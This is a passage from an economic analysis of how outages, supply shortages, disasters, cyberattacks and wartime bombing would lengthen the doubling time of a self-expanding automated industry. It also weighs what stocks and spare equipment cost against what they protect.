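For destructive losses, spreading the damage across many independent sites removes the extra slowdown from compounding, but the slowdown from the average loss remains. Suppose each site has a 1.5% yearly chance of losing 99% of its equipment. The baseline doubling time is 1.21 years if disasters strike sites separately and the industry redistributes capital, compared with 1.33 years if they strike every site together. With losses of 30%, the two doubling times differ by only 15 hours (own calculations). These figures assume that repair is equally fast in both cases, although widespread damage may well slow it.

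### Inputs that are all needed

With complementary inputs, correlation has the opposite effect. A factory that needs ten inputs, each available 99% of the time, runs 90% of the time if shortages occur independently and 99% of the time if they all coincide. With no input stocks and no wear, the industry that would double every year without shortages doubles in 1.11 years in the first case and 1.01 in the second. If half of each input's downtime came from causes common to all ten, such as power cuts, the factory would run 95% of the time (own calculations).

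When a factory needs all ten of its inputs, independent shortages do more harm than simultaneous ones because they stop the factory on different days. If all ten shortages coincide, the factory loses no more time than it would to one. Correlation therefore changes average output when inputs are complementary, a much larger effect than among interchangeable sites, where it changed only how much total output varied.

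Real industries have both kinds of relationship, because most factories need many inputs and can buy some of them from several suppliers. Suppose the factory has two suppliers for each of its ten inputs, each supplier is available 99% of the time, and either one can supply all the factory needs of that input. The table compares four patterns of failure (own calculations).

| Two suppliers of the same input | Suppliers of different inputs | Downtime per year |
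|---|---|---|
| Fail independently | Fail together | 53 minutes |
| Fail independently | Fail independently | 9 hours |
| Fail together | Fail together | 3.7 days |
| Fail together | Fail independently | 35 days |

The best arrangement has two complete supply chains, each with one supplier of every input and its own power grid. An outage on one grid stops ten suppliers, but the other ten can still provide everything. In the worst arrangement, both suppliers of each input share a dependency, such as a mine or a piece of software, that suppliers of other inputs do not have. Every supplier is equally reliable in all four cases, but downtime is almost a thousand times as long in the worst case as in the best.

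An average correlation for the whole industry would therefore be almost useless for predicting growth, because the effect of simultaneous failures depends on whether the plants that fail together make the same product or different ones.

Managers have some control over this pattern, especially for planned maintenance. Plants that supply different parts for the same machine should close in the same week, while plants that make the same part should close in different weeks. By the same reasoning, it is better to build several self-sufficient regions than to concentrate all steelmaking in one place and all chipmaking in another. An earthquake in a self-sufficient region destroys some of each kind of plant, and the other regions can keep producing without that region.

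Duplicate plants would be expensive for some products. A country might need only one plant to make a rare chemical, so a second would stand partly idle. Whether the second is worth building depends on how often the first fails and how long customers can manage without the chemical.

### A few very large firms

Thousands of firms do not protect an industry from fluctuations if a few of them produce most of the output. When firms of different sizes have independent shocks of equal relative variance σ², the variance of total output is

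σ² × (sum of the squared shares of output).

With N equal firms, the sum of squared output shares is 1/N, so it shrinks as firms are added. But if one firm produces 30% of the output, the sum can't fall below 0.09, no matter how many small firms produce the rest. The industry then varies at least about as much as one with eleven equal firms.

Firm sizes in real economies are often very unequal. Suppose the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size of the largest, and so on. The total output of ten thousand such firms fluctuates as much as that of 58 equal firms, and the output of a million fluctuates as much as that of 126 (own calculations). Multiplying the number of firms by a hundred reduces the swings in total output by only about a third, compared with nine-tenths if the firms were equal. The economist Xavier Gabaix made this argument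 in 2011 to explain why shocks to individual large companies can move a whole national economy.

Large firms usually grow more steadily than small ones, which weakens the effect without removing it. Schweitzer cites evidence that the variance of a firm's growth is proportional to its size raised to the power of about −0.2. A firm a thousand times larger than another would then have a quarter of the smaller firm's variance, rather than the thousandth it would have if it behaved like a thousand independent small firms (own calculations). Departments of one company presumably share managers, designs, software and suppliers, so their troubles tend to coincide.

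These swings would be visible in an automated industry's yearly output, but on their own they would barely change its doubling time. If each of the ten thousand unequal firms independently had a 1.5% yearly chance of losing all its equipment, the average loss would slow growth by 0.015 a year, just as it would with equal firms. The unequal sizes would add about two hours to the doubling time. Even losing the largest firm, which holds 10% of the equipment, would set the baseline industry back by only about two months (own calculations), if other firms could make the same products.

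If they could not, the firm's share of output would be a poor measure of its importance. Suppose a firm produces 0.1% of an industry's output and stops for 30 days. If its products are interchangeable with those of other firms, the industry loses the equivalent of 43 minutes of production. If every factory needs the firm's products and has no stocks of them, the industry loses all 30 days (own calculations).

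## How often industry stops and how long it takes to recover

The growth that industry loses to disruptions depends on how often plants stop and how long they take to restart. Power stations fail surprisingly often, but their customers rarely notice. The worst national disasters of the twentieth century reduced output by more than a quarter on average, and a typical country had one about every sixty years. Such different events are easier to compare when each is expressed as the share of a year's production lost.

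### Power stations and transmission lines

The best records come from the electricity industry. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability in the United States and Canada, publishes a forced outage rate for conventional power stations. This is roughly the share of their expected output that the stations fail to deliver because of unplanned breakdowns. The rate gives more weight to larger stations and excludes planned maintenance.

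The rate was 7.7% in 2024 and averaged 7.4% over five years, according to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025). At the average rate, a station that otherwise ran all year would be down for 27 days. The rate rose to 9.2% in 2025, according to the trade publication Utility Dive's report on NERC's 2026 edition. The American Public Power Association gives the historical norm as 7 to 8%.

Much of the increase came from coal plants, whose rate rose from 11.2% to 14.1% in a year, according to Montalbano's *NERC 2026 State of Reliability Bears Warnings for Colorado*, a commentary from an advocacy group. Most large coal units are over forty years old. They were designed to run steadily, but many now wear out faster because they start and stop to fit around wind and solar power.

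Very little of this reaches customers. In 2021, the worst of the five years to 2024, grid operators deliberately cut off customers for 70.5 hours during a February freeze. Electricity shortages that year left about 1,016 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet, according to NERC. That was 0.02% of the electricity the grid supplied, equivalent to every customer losing power for two hours (own calculation). In 2023 operators ordered no such cuts. These figures exclude outages caused by local damage to power lines, such as those from hurricanes Helene and Milton, which left 4.7 million customers without power in 2024.

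Spare generating capacity keeps the power on when power stations break down. North America has about twice as much generating capacity as it uses on average (own calculation). Most of the surplus exists to meet peak demand on hot afternoons and cold mornings, but at other times it covers breakdowns. An industry that ran evenly around the clock would have no peaks, so it would have to build spare power stations just to cover breakdowns.

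The length of an outage depends largely on what has to be replaced. Transmission outages last 12 hours on average when lightning disables a line and 99 hours when equipment in a substation fails. Such equipment failures cause 9% of transmission outages but a quarter of the hours lost. A typical line or transformer has an unplanned outage about once every six years and is out of service 0.07% of the time (own calculations, counting one line or transformer per outage).

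### Factories and robots

Factories have no equivalent of the forced outage rate. The closest official figure is capacity utilisation, which is actual output as a percentage of the most that plants could sustain on a "realistic work schedule", in the words of the St. Louis Fed's *Capacity Utilization* (FRED, 2026). US manufacturing ran at 75.8% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. It averaged 78.2% from 1972 to 2025 and fell to 63.4% in 2009, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026).

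The missing fifth should not be treated as breakdowns. Production fell in 2009 because customers bought less, not because machines became less reliable. The Census Bureau's *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)* lists statistics on plants' reasons for producing below capacity, but not on the hours lost for each reason.

Today's factories also have plenty of idle time for repairs. By some measures, manufacturing equipment in the United States runs only 55 of the 168 hours in a week (Gorodnichenko and Shapiro 2009, *Using the Survey of Plant Capacity to Measure Capital Utilization*). A machine that breaks in the evening and is fixed by morning may not reduce output at all, so even a perfect record of lost output would understate how often machines break. If breakdowns are proportional to hours of use, running the same equipment around the clock would about triple the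 number per year (own calculation).

Makers of industrial robot arms often advertise tens of thousands of hours between failures, but independent measurements are scarce. These figures can also make a production line seem more reliable than it would be. An arm that fails once every 50,000 hours and takes eight hours to repair is available 99.98% of the time. But a line with 200 such arms has a failure every 250 hours, and if each failure stops the whole line, the line loses 3% of its production (own calculations). Small stocks of half-finished parts between the arms would prevent most of that loss.

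Humanoid robots have a much shorter record. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported on eleven months of work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its robots had loaded over 90,000 metal parts and run for more than 1,250 hours. That is about 52 days of continuous work, too little to show how such a robot would hold up over several years. Figure reported that the forearm failed most often but did not publish a failure rate.

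Unreliable robots need not slow growth much if spares are available. Binder found that growth would remain fast even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumed, so keeping one spare robot for every ten at work would be a minor expense. Failures do more harm when they damage other equipment or stop all robots of one model at once.

### When suppliers stop

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan. The four worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5% of the country's output, but Japanese industrial production fell by about 15% that month. Power cuts and nervous consumers caused some of the fall, and shortages of components caused much of the rest.

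Vasco Carvalho, Makoto Nirei, Yukiko Saito and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi used the disaster as a natural experiment in a 2021 study, drawing on a credit-reporting agency's records of who supplied whom among hundreds of thousands of Japanese firms. They compared firms outside the disaster area that had a supplier or customer inside it with firms that had neither. Over the following year, sales growth was roughly three to four percentage points lower at the connected firms. Firms connected only through another firm also lost sales, but not as much. Using a model of the whole supply network, they estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year, which is equivalent to the whole economy stopping for less than two days.

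Firms that couldn't switch suppliers did much worse in the short run. Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar studied the American factories of Japanese companies and found that their output fell almost one for one with their imports from Japan. For a few months, these factories behaved much like those in simple models of complementary inputs. Japan's loss over a full year was far smaller, because most firms had no supplier in the disaster area and many of the others eventually found substitutes or resumed their orders.

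The earthquake also closed Renesas' Naka factory until June, and the same factory burned ten years later. A long closure once a decade is therefore possible for a plant in an earthquake zone, but that rate is probably not typical, since Naka is well known because of these two disruptions.

A short power cut can stop a complex plant for weeks, so counting only the hours without electricity can miss most of the lost production. During the February 2021 freeze, Samsung's chip factory in Austin, Texas, lost power and did not return to near-normal production until late March. Making a chip takes months and hundreds of processing steps, and an unplanned stop can ruin unfinished wafers and contaminate equipment.

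The freeze and the Naka fire both worsened a chip shortage that had already begun. Car makers had cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, and chipmakers had sold the capacity to makers of computers and phones. In September 2021 the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that car makers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year because of the shortage. They built about 80 million, so they lost roughly 9% of the year's potential output (own calculation). The shortage continued through 2022 and eased in 2023.

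In 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the car maker Jaguar Land Rover from the start of September until 8 October, when a gradual restart began. Five weeks of production is about a tenth of a year's output. Total British car production that September was 27% lower than a year earlier. The attack paused production without destroying any machinery, but thousands of suppliers and dealers also lost business.

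Later the same month, a fire stopped a large rolling mill at the Novelis aluminium plant in Oswego, New York, which supplied much of the American car industry. In October Ford estimated that the fire would reduce its output by 90,000 to 100,000 vehicles by the end of the year. It planned to make about 50,000 extra trucks in 2026, partly by adding a third crew at its factory in Dearborn. Ford could hope to make up about half of the lost production because the Dearborn factory had idle hours.

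The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 affected far more plants, but operators had restored almost all power by the next morning. If every factory in both countries had stopped for 18 hours, they would have lost 0.2% of a year's production (own calculation), plus whatever the most delicate plants lost while restarting.

### Depressions, wars and a pandemic

The economist Robert Barro has compiled the best-known record of national economic disasters. In *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, Barro (2007) counts falls of at least 15% in output per head over consecutive years. There were 60 such falls in 35 countries over the twentieth century, or on average one per country every 58 years. They ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%. Multiplying frequency by size gives an expected loss of about 0.5% a year. Lowering the threshold to 10% adds 21 cases.

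Output can fall without a loss of equipment. In the United States between 1929 and 1933, most factories were intact but had too few customers, so the Depression resembled a long, partial pause. In wartime France, output fell because of destruction, shortages and occupation. If a typical disaster lowered output by 29% over four years and recovery took another four, a country would lose 1.16 years of production each time. At a frequency of 1.7% a year, the average loss would be 2% of production (own calculations).

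Output often fails to catch up with its earlier trend, which makes the loss larger. Barro finds little sign that rich countries' economies generally return to a fixed trend. The United States is an exception, having roughly regained its old trend after the Depression and the Second World War. Self-expanding industry would also fail to catch up, because it would already be growing at its maximum rate.

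The disasters also came in clusters. The Second World War accounts for 18 of the 60 cases, the Great Depression for 16 and the First World War for 13. A worldwide industry would therefore have faced three large correlated shocks during the century, each hitting between 37% and 51% of the countries in the sample (own calculation). Spreading factories across several countries would have protected a firm less than the average frequency of disasters suggests.

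The 2020 pandemic caused a milder but very sudden disruption. Industrial production in the United States fell by about a sixth between February and April. Production for the whole year was about 7% lower than in 2019, equivalent to stopping all industry for 26 days, and manufacturing took more than a year to regain its earlier level. Factories closed because workers might infect one another and because customers stayed at home, and neither reason would apply directly to robots building more robots.

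Pindyck and Wang estimated the risk of catastrophe from financial data, and their estimates changed greatly between drafts. In September 2009 they could establish only that the average yearly chance of a catastrophe was below 4%. The 1.5% yearly chance of losing about 30% of capital comes from the January 2011 draft, where the average loss ranged from 17% to 30% depending on how strongly people dislike risk. The October 2012 revision replaced these figures a year before the paper appeared in a journal.

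In the revised version, shocks of all sizes hit the American capital stock about once every 1.4 years, and the average shock destroys only 4% of it. The table shows how often Pindyck and Wang expect larger losses, with intervals calculated for this report.

| Share of capital destroyed | Chance per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 6.2% | 16 years |
| 15% or more | 1.7% | 59 years |
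| 20% or more | 0.4% | 240 years |
| 30% or more | 0.02% | 5,300 years |

At the 15% threshold, the frequency is the same as Barro's, but the average loss is 19% instead of 29%. The greatest change is in the largest losses. The 2011 draft, with an average loss of 30%, implied a loss of at least 30% about once every 150 years (own calculations).

The revision infers the shocks from monthly returns on American shares between 1947 and 2008, using their variance, their skewness and how often extreme months occurred. No shock in that period destroyed a tenth of the capital stock, so the figures for large losses are extrapolations that hold only if large and small losses follow the same mathematical curve. A nuclear war differs in kind from a bad month on the stock market, so the estimate of one disaster in 5,300 years may be far too optimistic.

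The estimates of average loss are more robust. In the revised model, losses of 10% or more destroy about 0.9% of capital a year. A historical study by Barro and José Ursúa, which Pindyck and Wang use for comparison, found falls of at least 10% in output or consumption in 3.8% of years, with an average size of 20 to 22%. That implies an average loss of 0.8% a year (own calculations). The two estimates are close even though they come from very different methods and the first measures capital, including skills and patents, while the second measures output or consumption.

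### German industry under bombing

War is an extreme test of whether industry can grow while someone is trying to stop it. At the end of the Second World War, analysts from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey examined German factories and company records and questioned captured officials. They found that arms production had risen through most of the bombing campaign, peaking in July 1944 at more than three times its level at the start of 1942. Germany built about 15,600 aircraft in 1942 and 39,800 in 1944, although Allied bombers attacked most of its large aircraft factories over that period.

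The survey estimated that the bombing reduced German production by about 9% in 1943 and 17% in 1944. Output still rose because other changes outweighed these losses. Many factories had been working a single shift and had spare machines, managers simplified designs, and the regime moved workers and materials out of civilian production and used forced labour on a vast scale. The heaviest bombing also came late, with only about 28% of the bombs dropped on Germany falling before July 1944.

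The historian Adam Tooze argues that bombing did more harm than the rising totals suggest. After more than a year of rapid growth, German arms production barely increased in the second half of 1943. He attributes this largely to British attacks on the Ruhr, the centre of coal and steel. For self-expanding industry, this stagnation is more worrying than the figure of 9%, because doubling time depends on how fast production grows.

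Attacks on factories that made a single product often had less effect than the attackers hoped. In 1943 American bombers badly damaged the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt, on which much of German industry seemed to depend. The survey found no measurable effect on essential war production. Manufacturers drew on stocks, redesigned machines to use fewer bearings, bought from abroad and moved production to other sites. Buffers gave them time to rebuild, and the bombers did not return often enough to stop them.

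Attacks on Germany's fuel supply succeeded because bombers hit the same plants repeatedly. Germany made much of its fuel from coal in a few very large plants, which produced 316,000 tons a month before the attacks began in May 1944. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 tons in September. Engineers repeatedly restarted the largest plant, Leuna, within days or weeks, but bombers struck it 22 times in about eleven months, or roughly once every two weeks. Leuna averaged only 9% of its capacity over that period because each raid came before the plant had recovered from the last. Disasters lead to permanent reconstruction in the same way in Hallegatte and Hourcade's model.

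The attack on railways and canals then brought down the rest of industry. The number of railway wagons loaded each week fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 550,000 by mid-December and 214,000 in early March 1945. Coal piled up at the mines while steelworks and power stations ran out. Undamaged factories stopped for lack of fuel and parts. Germany's loss of territory and raw materials also contributed, but the survey considered the attack on transport decisive.

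Germany's experience suggests that an automated industry could withstand many scattered attacks on its factories and still be vulnerable to repeated attacks on electricity or transport. It would also lack the idle shifts and civilian output that let Germany expand production under bombing. An attacker today might not need thousands of aircraft, since a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover, a large car maker. But Germany had few ways to replace its fuel plants, while an industry that doubled every 14 months could build power stations in many places and keep spares.

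### Losses that growth estimates already include

The table shows the loss in each of the main cases as a share of a year's production. The last column spreads each loss over twenty years, an arbitrary interval that makes the losses easier to compare with yearly rates (own calculations).

| Disruption | What lost production | Loss in one year | Average if it came every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
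| Naka fire, 2021 | One chip production line | 15% | 0.7% |
| Cyberattack, 2025 | One car maker | 10% | 0.5% |
| Chip shortage, 2021 | The world's car makers | 9% | 0.4% |
| Earthquake, 2011 | Japan's whole economy | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Pandemic, 2020 | All US industry | 7% | 0.4% |
| Bombing, 1944 | German war production | 17% | 0.9% |

The first two losses would mostly average out across an industry unless others depended on the same products. The pandemic and the bombing affected whole industries at once, but at this frequency they would still cause losses of less than 1% a year. War would have a much greater effect if it lasted for years, as it did in Germany.

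Forced outages at power stations look far worse, at 7 to 9% of output, but the baseline growth rate already accounts for much of that loss. It allows for routine repairs, though not for supply failures that reach customers. Binder's tables also include the power stations the economy needs, at their actual output, so subtracting another 8% for breakdowns would count many of the same lost hours twice.

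Some destructive losses are also counted as wear. The US national accounts treat ordinary accidental damage, such as routine factory fires, as part of depreciation, but record destruction from major disasters separately. Pindyck and Wang likewise describe the small shocks in their model as random depreciation. Shocks of all sizes in the model destroy 3% of capital a year, more than three times as much as the shocks that each destroy at least 10% (own calculation). Using the full 3% as a disaster rate would double-count wear that Binder has already deducted.

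The historical records also overlap. Barro's disasters include both world wars, so adding a separate allowance for wartime bombing would count the same events twice. Demand slumps, such as those of the 1930s and 2009, should probably not count for an industry that uses everything it makes to expand. With these overlaps removed, large economies have lost on average about 1 or 2% of each year's production to supply failures and disasters (own estimate). That average combines long quiet periods with a few terrible years, and it does not apply to an industry at war.

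### Whether robots would be more reliable than workers

Robots would remove some causes of stoppages, because they don't strike or catch infections. They could also start repairs at any hour. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton, the American power industry needed nearly 50,000 workers from at least 34 states to restore power. An automated industry could keep repair robots in every region, although the robots would need power themselves.

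Faster repair crews would make little difference when the delay comes from missing equipment. At Naka the last replacement machine arrived more than two months after the fire, and substation failures last so long partly because large electrical equipment is hard to replace. A fast-growing industry could divert new machines from other sites to a damaged plant. This would not help if the only factory that made a needed machine was the one that had burned.

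Identical robots with identical software could fail together in ways that human workers do not. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide within hours. Airlines, hospitals and some factories lost their systems at the same time, although they had no other connection. CrowdStrike withdrew the update quickly, but technicians had to restart many computers by hand. If robots did this work, engineers would have to make sure that the same fault could not disable them too.

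Dependence on data centres could also make factories more likely to stop at the same time. In February 2025 a fault on a transmission line led data centres in eastern North America to reduce their demand on the grid by 1.8 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, according to Utility Dive. Data centres often switch to backup power when the voltage changes, so the computers may well have kept running. But a sudden drop in demand can disturb the grid that everyone else relies on, including the factories that the computers control.

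New technology brings new kinds of accident. In January 2025, overheating destroyed a 300-megawatt battery facility during routine testing. NERC noted that other kinds of power plant almost never suffer such a permanent, unplanned loss, although it did not consider battery fires a serious threat to the grid as a whole. The facility had an older, warehouse-style design, which suggests that engineers had already learned to build safer facilities.

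The age of the equipment could make failures more or less frequent. Old coal plants fail often because their parts are worn, and an industry growing at the baseline rate would have few old machines. But new machines also fail often in their first months, when manufacturing defects and design errors show up. Designers normally correct these faults as they gain experience. They could learn a great deal about a robot's reliability from five years of records, but by then the baseline industry would be 19 times its original size (own calculation), and most of its robots might be of a newer design.

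## Doubling times recalculated, with and without buffers

Nobody has run a self-expanding industry, so nobody knows how often disruptions would stop one. The best substitute for that data is a range of cases, from disruption somewhat worse than large economies have experienced to a level that would suggest war or sabotage. Each case starts from the baseline growth rate of 0.59 a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.17 years.

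### Low, middle and high rates of disruption

The stoppage figures come from a survey that the consultancy McKinsey reported in Fortune (2020), covering dozens of supply chain experts in the car, aerospace, consumer electronics and pharmaceutical industries. The experts said that shocks halt supply and production for one to two weeks every two years, for one to two months every 3.7 years on average, and for two months or longer about every five years. The low case includes only the shortest disruptions, the middle case adds those of one to two months, and the high case adds the longest, which are assumed to last three months each. If the shorter disruptions last for the midpoint of their ranges, industry is halted for 1.4%, 4.8% or 9.8% of the time in the three cases.

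These figures describe single companies. They also apply to a whole industry if companies are interchangeable and stop at different times, because the industry then loses the same share of its output as the average company loses of its time. The figures are too low if stoppages spread to customers, and too high if stocks or rival suppliers fill the gap, as they largely did in Japan after the 2011 earthquake. The high case may also count some stoppages twice, because the McKinsey Global Institute's interval of 3.7 years is for disruptions of a month or longer, which would already include the longest ones. Counting those only once gives a downtime of 7.3%.

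Each destructive loss in the three cases removes 30% of the equipment. In the low case, a loss occurs every 67 years on average, which is the rate in Pindyck and Wang's 2011 draft and close to the frequency of Barro's economic disasters. The middle case doubles that rate. The high case has a loss every ten years on average, which no peacetime record supports. In all three cases, industry grows at half its usual rate after each loss until it is back to its old size, which doubles the setback, measured in natural logarithms, from 0.357 to 0.713.

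Stoppages and losses combine in one formula:

long-run growth rate = g − s·(g + d) − 0.713·k.

Here s is the share of time that industry stands still, d is the rate of wear (0.07 a year), and k is the number of destructive losses a year. The table gives the results (own calculations).

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time at a standstill | 1.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Interval between 30% losses | 67 years | 33 years | 10 years |
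| Growth lost to stoppages, per year | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.065 |
| Growth lost to destruction and slow repair, per year | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.071 |
| Long-run growth rate per year | 0.570 | 0.537 | 0.454 |
| Doubling time in years | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.53 |

Disruptions lengthen the doubling time by about two weeks in the low case, six weeks in the middle case and a little over four months in the high case. Even in the low case, industry loses the equivalent of 3% of its production, more than the perhaps 1 or 2% that large economies have lost to such events in the past.

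The table has no separate deduction for routine maintenance, small accidents, volatility, or power station breakdowns that customers never notice, because that would count those losses twice. It also leaves out slumps in demand.

The results depend heavily on repair speed. If the surviving plants could rebuild at full speed, the doubling time in the high case would be 1.42 years instead of 1.53 (own calculation).

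### The same disruptions at other growth rates

The baseline is one of several published growth rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also gives 0.32 a year for an economy whose owners consume part of the output, and 0.45 for one that runs on solar power and batteries, before accounting for construction delays. A 3.5-month delay lowers the solar figure to about 0.40 (own calculation). This fits Binder's August article, which puts the doubling time of an electrified economy at today's production costs closer to two years than one. For production methods adapted to robots, his range is 1 to 2 a year. The next table applies the three cases to each of these rates and gives doubling times in months (own calculations).

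| Growth rate without disruptions | No disruptions | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (owners consume part of output) | 26.0 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 39.5 |
| 0.40 (solar power and batteries) | 20.8 | 21.7 | 23.4 | 29.4 |
| 0.59 (baseline) | 14.1 | 14.6 | 15.5 | 18.3 |
| 1.0 (adapted to robots, lower figure) | 8.3 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| 2.0 (adapted to robots, upper figure) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

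The high case adds 52% to the doubling time of the slowest economy and 16% to that of the fastest. A loss every ten years lowers every growth rate by 0.071, which is more than a fifth of the slowest economy's rate (0.32) but less than a twentieth of the fastest's (2.0).

Binder's rates for current utilisation and for a 168-hour week do not belong in the table, because the first already includes supply failures and the second leaves no time even for maintenance.

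Disruptions affect the doubling time less than the choice of growth rate does. At the baseline, going from the low disruption case to the high one adds less than four months, while the undisturbed doubling times in the table range from four months to more than two years.

### What would double the doubling time

For the doubling time to double, the long-run growth rate has to halve. If stoppages alone are responsible, industry must stand still for a share

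g/(2(g + d)) = 0.59/(2 × 0.66) = 0.447

of the time, or about 163 days a year. The share is below one half because idle equipment keeps wearing out. Growth would cease altogether at 89%. In the high case, every rate of disruption would have to be 2.2 times as high to reach the same point (own calculations).

Rare shortages can idle a factory for much of the year if it needs many inputs and keeps no stocks. With a hundred inputs, each missing at random for just over two days a year, a factory would stand idle 45% of the time (own calculation). If the shortages are short, modest stocks prevent nearly all of this downtime, so the main danger comes from inputs that are hard to store, such as electricity.

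A single plant on which everything depends could also do it. If such a plant took 97 days to recover, as the chip line at Naka did, it would have to fail about every seven months (own calculation). Accidents are very unlikely to happen that often, but an attacker might strike that often, as Allied bombers did at Leuna.

In peacetime, slow repair is the most plausible way for disruptions to double the doubling time. If only 5% of output can go into repairs, a 30% loss can delay expansion for about 11 years, so one such loss every 22 years would double the doubling time. With repair at full speed, a loss of that size would have to occur every 14.5 months to have the same effect (own calculations). The frequency of disasters therefore matters much less than whether a few irreplaceable items, such as large transformers, hold up all the other repairs.

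A fragile supply network, by contrast, can go from doubling about every year and a half to not growing at all after a slight drop in reliability. An owner who planned to act when the doubling time reached two years would get no warning.

### Hazards per year and hazards per doubling

Davidson and Hadshar suggest that better technology might eventually shorten the doubling time to weeks or days. The effect of disruptions on such an industry depends on what sets their frequency.

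If disruptions with a fixed yearly rate, such as earthquakes, stop industry 3% of the time, they lengthen the doubling time by about 3% on average, whether it is fourteen months or two weeks. But an expansion with a two-week doubling time is rarely delayed by close to that average. Ten doublings take twenty weeks, and if month-long stoppages come about once every three years, there is an 88% chance that none occurs in that time. If one does, it lengthens the expansion by more than a fifth (own calculations).

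Other disruptions, such as faults in new designs, come with each round of building. If there are n stoppages per doubling and each has a recovery time R, then, ignoring wear,

doubling time = undisturbed doubling time + n × R.

One month-long stoppage per ten doublings adds an average of a tenth of a month, or about three days, to each doubling. This would barely change the baseline industry's doubling time, but an industry that doubled every two weeks would need 17 days instead, 22% longer. Even if factories could copy themselves instantly, the stoppages alone would keep the doubling time at about three days.

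Destructive losses follow a different pattern because an industry that grows faster also rebuilds faster. The table shows how much a month-long stoppage or a 30% loss adds to the doubling time. It assumes repair at full speed, and uses a 12-year interval because the baseline industry takes about that long to double ten times (own calculations).

| Disruption | Added to a 14-month doubling | Added to a two-week doubling |
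|---|---|---|
| Month-long stoppage every 12 years | 3 days | 2 hours |
| Month-long stoppage every ten doublings | 3 days | 3 days |
| 30% loss every 12 years | 23 days | 33 minutes |
| 30% loss every ten doublings | 23 days | 18 hours |

The troublesome disruptions for very fast growth are therefore stoppages that recur every few rounds of building and take a fixed time to clear. But recovery time may not be fixed. Robots that can build a factory in days could presumably also repair one in days, and if recovery time shrank in proportion to the doubling time, the percentage loss would stay the same. Some delays would not shrink, such as the time concrete takes to harden or the time investigators need to trace a fault that has stopped every machine of one model.

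Rapid growth also hides faults that appear with age. Suppose a robot's bearings fail after six months. In an industry that doubles every two weeks, only about one robot in 8,000 has reached that age, so the failures are barely visible. If the industry then stopped growing, half of its robots would later reach that age within a single two-week period (own calculations).

### What buffers cost

Suppose that, as a buffer, all reinvested output spends a month in stock before being used. This has the same effect as adding a month to the construction delay. It lowers growth from 0.59 to about 0.56 a year, including the effect on replacement equipment, and lengthens the doubling time by almost three weeks. A month's stoppage every three years would lower growth only to 0.572, so the buffer slows growth slightly more than the stoppages it would prevent (own calculations).

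Idle spare equipment is worse value still. If a tenth of all machines stand in reserve and age like the rest, the effect is the same as a permanent 10% standstill:

0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.524 a year.

The doubling time is then 1.32 years. A general reserve of this size reduces growth as much as all the stoppages in the high case combined (own calculation).

Spare hours provide slack with a smaller loss of growth. At Binder's full-production level, growth is 0.55 a year instead of 0.59, and plants could use nights and weekends to catch up after a stoppage. If they always caught up completely, growth would be faster with spare hours than without them once stoppages would otherwise take up more than 6% of the time (own calculation), which happens only in the high case.

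Faster construction could offset the growth lost by holding a large stock. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that shortening the average delay for structures from six months to three raises growth from 0.66 to 0.70 a year, with an average delay of about five weeks for equipment and before accounting for the higher costs of mining and energy. This gain of 0.04 is larger than the growth lost by holding a month's stock of everything. A three-month average delay corresponds to about six months of building, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

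### Why a few stocks and spares still pay

The case for buffers is much stronger for the few inputs whose absence can stop all other production, because a stock's cost depends on its value, while its benefit depends on how much production it protects. If indispensable inputs make up 1% of reinvested output, a month's stock of them costs a hundredth as much as a month's stock of everything, yet it can prevent the same month of standstill.

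If a shortage would stop all industry for a month once a decade, a month's stock of the scarce inputs is worth holding as long as they make up less than about a fifth of reinvested output. If the shortage comes only once a century, the limit is about 2%. Electronics make up 6.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. If their share of reinvested output is the same, a month's stock is worth holding when a lack of electronics would otherwise stop industry for a month more than about once every 30 years (own calculations). The 2021 chip shortage lasted far longer than a month, although it never stopped car production altogether.

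To see how well-chosen buffers could change the three cases, suppose that industry holds two months' stock of critical inputs worth 5% of reinvested output, which lowers growth by 0.003 a year. Suppose also that half of the stoppages come from shortages that stocks can bridge for up to two months, and the rest from other causes, such as power cuts or faulty software. Industry may also keep 1% of its equipment as spares, chosen so that repairs after a disaster can go ahead at full speed. These spares lower growth by another 0.007 a year. The table gives the doubling times in years (own calculations).

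| Case | No buffers | Stocks | Stocks and spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Middle | 1.29 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| High | 1.53 | 1.45 | 1.37 |

In the low case, the stocks shorten the doubling time by a day or two and the spares lengthen it by a day, so the buffers make little difference. In the high case, the two together recover almost half of the time lost to disruptions. The spares are a net benefit if 30% losses come more often than once every 54 years. They therefore roughly break even at the frequency of past economic disasters and are clearly worthwhile for an owner who expects a war.

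This assumes that managers know which inputs are critical, but they often find out only after a shortage. A stock also loses value if designs change quickly, because a chip that fits last year's robot may be useless in this year's. Widely used materials, and spares for machines whose design rarely changes, are safer investments.

### How long a thousandfold expansion takes

At the baseline rate, industry takes 11.7 years to double ten times, which multiplies it by 1,024. Few large losses can occur in that time, so the actual delay depends heavily on luck.

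The table shows the results for the three cases without buffers, assuming stoppages and losses occur randomly and independently (own calculations). The last column gives the range containing the middle 80% of outcomes.

| Case | Chance of no 30% loss | Median time in years | Range in years |
|---|---|---|---|
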